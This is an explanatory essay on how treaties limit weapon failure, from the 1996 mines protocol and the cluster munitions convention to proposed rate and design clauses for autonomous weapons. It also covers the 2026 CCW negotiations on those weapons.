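Armies can scatter mines from aircraft or artillery, and nobody can record exactly where each one lands. The 1996 protocol belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. It requires scattered anti-personnel mines to have two safeguards. A self-destruct mechanism blows the mine up after a set time. If that fails, self-deactivation makes the mine harmless because something essential runs out, usually a battery. Out of every 1,000 mines that have armed themselves:

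- no more than 100 may fail to self-destruct within 30 days
- no more than one may still work as a mine after 120 days.

If a tenth of the mines fail to self-destruct, self-deactivation can fail in no more than one in 100 of those to keep the overall rate within one in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). A shared cause of failure can help here, although it usually makes a backup less useful. In a mine that needs battery power to explode, a dead battery disables both the self-destruct mechanism and the mine.

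Testers can check these limits with ordinary methods. To show the one-in-1,000 limit with 95% confidence, they need to test 2,995 mines without a failure, and they can lay them all at once and check them after 120 days. The result may depend on cold or damp, but not on who walks past.

The protocol has no inspectors, so other governments have to rely on each party's annual report on how it meets the technical requirements. Governments could also put off compliance for older mines for up to nine years. A mine that kills a child on the twelfth day counts towards neither limit, because it has worked as designed. That is one reason more than 120 states signed a separate treaty in 1997 that bans anti-personnel mines, however reliably they switch themselves off.

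### Design features for cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans most weapons that scatter bomblets. It exempts a munition that has all of these features:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruct mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature.

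The M85 fails on every point. A shell carries 49 of them, and each weighs about 300 grams and does not detect targets. The backup fuze works by burning rather than electronically.

Some governments had wanted to exempt any munition that left no more than 1% duds. The M85 was the best argument against this, because it came close to that rate in tests but left roughly ten times as many duds at the sites measured in Lebanon. A percentage also doesn't limit the total number of duds, since an army that fires a million bomblets with a 1% failure rate leaves 10,000. Outsiders could find out the true rate only after a war, by counting duds in fields where people were already trying to live, whereas anyone with a sample of the munition can check the number and weight of its submunitions.

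The United States, which has not joined the convention, tried setting a maximum failure rate. In 2008 the Department of Defense decided that after 2018 it would stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline because too few replacements were available.

The design features don't guarantee reliability. A munition with nine heavy submunitions would be legal even if two of them usually failed. The negotiators accepted this because each munition could never leave more than nine duds.

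The third feature is particularly relevant to autonomous weapons. Germany's SMArt 155 shell, which meets the criteria, releases two submunitions. Each descends by parachute, scans a small area with infrared and radar sensors, and fires at a vehicle it detects. The negotiators treated automatic target detection as a safety feature because it was better than covering a field with explosives. But they did not limit how often the sensors could pick the wrong vehicle, so a submunition that mistook a bus for a tank would still count as "designed to detect and engage a single target object".

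### Testing a clause that sets a rate

A clause for autonomous weapons modelled on the mines protocol might read:

> A state may use an autonomous weapon only if tests in the intended conditions show, with 95% confidence, that no more than one launch in 1,000 leads to an attack on a person or object outside the written target description. The result expires when the state changes the targeting software, the sensors or the conditions of use.

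The error rate depends heavily on what is counted. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones. Of these, 900 find nothing and destroy themselves, 99 hit missile launchers and one hits a bus. That is one wrong attack per 1,000 launches, but one per 100 attacks. If the army then launches another 1,000 drones over empty sea, the rate per launch falls to one in 2,000, although the danger to buses has not changed. Counting errors per launch is probably best, provided that test flights pass as many civilian vehicles as real flights would. A rate per vehicle passed would not give the risk of a flight, which also depends on how many vehicles the drone passes.

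The weapon must be tested separately in open country and in towns, each with and without snow. Each of these four sets of conditions requires 2,995 flights without a wrong attack, for a total of 11,980. If engineers retrain the classifier every month and the tests are repeated each time, the army needs 143,760 test flights a year. In practice, the army would update the software less often, delaying corrections that might have saved lives. The clause could reduce this problem by exempting from retesting any change that only makes the weapon hold its fire more often, such as a ban on attacks in low sun.

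Verification is harder still. According to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye insisted that the CCW meeting's final report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. Inspectors could test a weapon without either by bringing their own vehicles and watching what it did. But an enemy could learn from every recorded mistake which disguises fool the weapon, so a state would want a neutral laboratory to keep the results secret.

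The inspectors would also need to know that the army was using the version they had tested. They could compare the cryptographic hashes of the two versions. A hash is a short code calculated from the whole program. It changes if anyone alters even one character, but it does not reveal the program itself. A different hash would show that the army had changed the software but not whether the change mattered, and the army could load a different version after the inspectors left.

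States could adapt one part of the mines protocol to drones with little change. They could agree that, of the drones that come down without attacking, no more than one in 1,000 may still be able to explode a day later. Testers could check this using drones without explosives. If a separate timer disarmed the warhead, retraining the classifier would not affect the test result.

### Testing a clause that limits design

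A clause modelled on the cluster munitions treaty might read:

A state may use an autonomous weapon only if it carries one warhead of at most five kilograms, attacks only when two different kinds of sensor indicate a military vehicle, and stays armed for at most ten minutes in an area set before launch. A timer that software can't reset must then disarm it.

The two clauses produce different results for the same weapons. The drone in this table is the loitering munition from the earlier evidence checklist, which arms itself for five minutes and requires consistent readings from its camera and a radio receiver.

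| Weapon | Rate clause | Design clause |
|---|---|---|
| The drone, in open country | Not yet allowed, because testers have made only 300 live flights | Allowed |
| The drone, over a town | Banned, because it would make a wrong attack on about 30% of flights | Allowed |
| Harpy, which hunts radars for more than two and a half hours | Might be allowed where no civilian radars operate | Banned, because it searches too long and with one kind of sensor |
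| A ship's automatic missile defence | Might be allowed where no friendly or civilian aircraft fly | Banned, because it must stay ready day and night |

The second row is the most serious problem for the design clause. Negotiators could solve it by adding a rule about where the weapon may be used. The CCW's protocol on incendiary weapons already has such a rule, which forbids dropping them from aircraft on military targets within a concentration of civilians. A similar ban would keep the drone out of towns without anyone having to measure its error rate there.

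Ship defences would need an exemption, but a narrow one. An exemption for all missile defence systems would also cover Patriot batteries, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The clause also needs to limit the number of weapons, since an army could launch 1,000 drones that each complied with it.

Inspectors could weigh the warhead and test the timer on a sample drone, and the results would remain valid after most software updates. The rule about two sensors is harder to check, because the drone's software determines whether the sensors agree. A state could also comply with the rule by using two sensors that were both bad at recognising buses.

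It would therefore be better for a treaty to limit how weapons are designed and where they are used, and to leave failure rates to national testing. The treaty could still require each state to record, before testing began, the maximum rate of wrong attacks it would accept. Other governments could not easily check this figure, but investigators could ask for it after an accident.

### Banning or grading unpredictable weapons

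Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The proposal includes no numerical limit or list of features, so somebody has to decide how much understanding is sufficient. Blanchard and colleagues object that predictability is a spectrum. They place mechanical systems that can hardly adapt at one end and systems too risky and ineffective for any army to use at the other, and they think armies are unlikely to meet either extreme in practice.

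Their alternative is to grade the risk, using a method from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Assessors would consider four things together:

- the hazard, including the warhead and the weapon's tendency to make mistakes
- the exposure, meaning the people and objects within reach
- the vulnerability of those people, who may have had no warning or be unable to leave
- the response, such as an abort command or a time limit.

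Assessors would then compare the result with the risk that a community is willing to accept. They would also consider how good the evidence was, which is the most useful part of the scheme for weapons with learned components because it would distinguish a failure rate measured in 2,995 flights from the same rate guessed by an expert.

The difficulty is deciding whose willingness to accept risk counts. The army that launches a drone and the people who live below it will not accept the same amount. Blanchard and colleagues want a forum with many kinds of participants to settle this, but they concede that a global community is harder to define than a national one.

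The Red Cross has since made its own proposals more specific. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for two additions to the draft then under discussion, one of which would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including attacks on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Fortune (2026) reported that the ICRC and the UN Secretary-General issued a joint appeal that month in which they called the targeting of humans by machines a "moral red line" but did not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

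The other addition would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank does not change its purpose in this way. The restriction would prevent errors caused by outdated information about an object's use, but a classifier could still mistake a bus for a tank, so a treaty would also need limits on place and time.

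Russia and the United States prefer to leave most limits on failure to national review and testing. At a preparatory meeting in September, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia accepted that humans must control autonomous weapons but said that each state should choose the form of control. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and argued that the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The United States has been willing to accept some written rules if they rest on existing humanitarian law. It joined Australia, Canada, Estonia, Japan and others in submitting draft articles of that kind, which appear in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

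National review has practical advantages. A government knows its own weapons, can keep their weaknesses secret and can test a new version in days, whereas a treaty may take years to amend. But in a 1996 protocol, states agreed to limit how many mines could fail to switch themselves off, even though the law already banned indiscriminate attacks, as it does now. Russia and the United States are both parties to that protocol, so they have already accepted numerical limits on failure under the same convention.

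### What the negotiating text requires

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), open to all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, worked on a draft from 2024 to 2026. The December 2025 version, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit the use of LAWS whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. How strict this is depends on what counts as an effect. Few drones with learned components would pass if a commander must foresee which objects they will hit, but many would pass if the commander only needs to know that the worst result is one small explosion within a certain area.

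The draft also said that states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". These are the right things to limit, but the draft gave no figures. An army could set a duration of five minutes or 24 hours and comply either way. Other provisions called for:

- realistic testing
- a way to deactivate the weapon in time, or a mechanism by which it destroys or disables itself
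- human approval before the weapon significantly changes its own mission, including through learning in the field
- a new review after any modification with a significant effect on how the weapon selects and attacks targets.

According to the ICRC, by July 2026 the draft also required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be "adequately predictable and reliable". Here too, "adequately" lets each government set the standard.

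The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, after late changes. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" in the last week and that important paragraphs had disappeared. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said the report still requires people to be able to understand a weapon's anticipated effects in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not reflect all the progress but was good enough to start negotiations.

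The report's description of an autonomous weapon could make testing harder. It covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the new wording may include loose networks, in which a different sensor, program or weapon takes part in each attack. It may be impossible to know before an attack which combination will count as the weapon.

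A network with ten sensors, five analysis programs and eight launchers can combine one of each in 400 ways. Testing every combination 2,995 times would take almost 1.2 million trials. But the old wording might have let an army test only the launcher, even if a distant program had chosen the target. It would be more practical to test the programs and sensors thoroughly and forbid combinations that nobody has tried.

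### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The group's mandate was due to end in 2026, so the parties had to decide at the CCW's review conference in November what to do next. Many wanted to begin negotiating a treaty. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 states ready to negotiate from the group's text, including 70 of the CCW's parties, and 130 that supported a binding instrument in general. Those 76 had endorsed versions of the text from before September's late changes.

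Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort. In October they proposed 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028, as Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

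During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. JURIST, a legal news service, makes the weaker claim that the 98 states support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Even on the lower counts, more than half of the CCW's 128 parties wanted negotiations. But the CCW decides by consensus, so a single party can block a decision.

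*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened over the last two days. The proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold strongly favours a treaty, and some of the account comes from delegates talking in corridors, but JURIST reports the same result.

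The Group of Governmental Experts has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and the parties will decide only afterwards whether to make it legally binding. According to JURIST, the United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions, while Russia argued that humanitarian law already covers these weapons and that the talks must take account of states' defence interests. Opposing governments replied that the laws of war had not been designed for automated targeting decisions. In den Bosch had warned Reuters (2026) in March that technology would overtake states if they waited.

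The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", because the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Thöni's view is reasonable, since the parties could have ended the talks, but the new mandate does not commit anyone to any limit on failure.

The two years could still be useful if the experts replaced words such as "adequately" with figures for time, area and warhead size, even in a voluntary text. Armies could adopt these figures as national rules, and negotiators could later make them binding. Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate outside the CCW, as others did for cluster munitions. No single state could then veto the text, but the most important military powers might stay away. The United States, Russia and China have never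 joined the Convention on Cluster Munitions.
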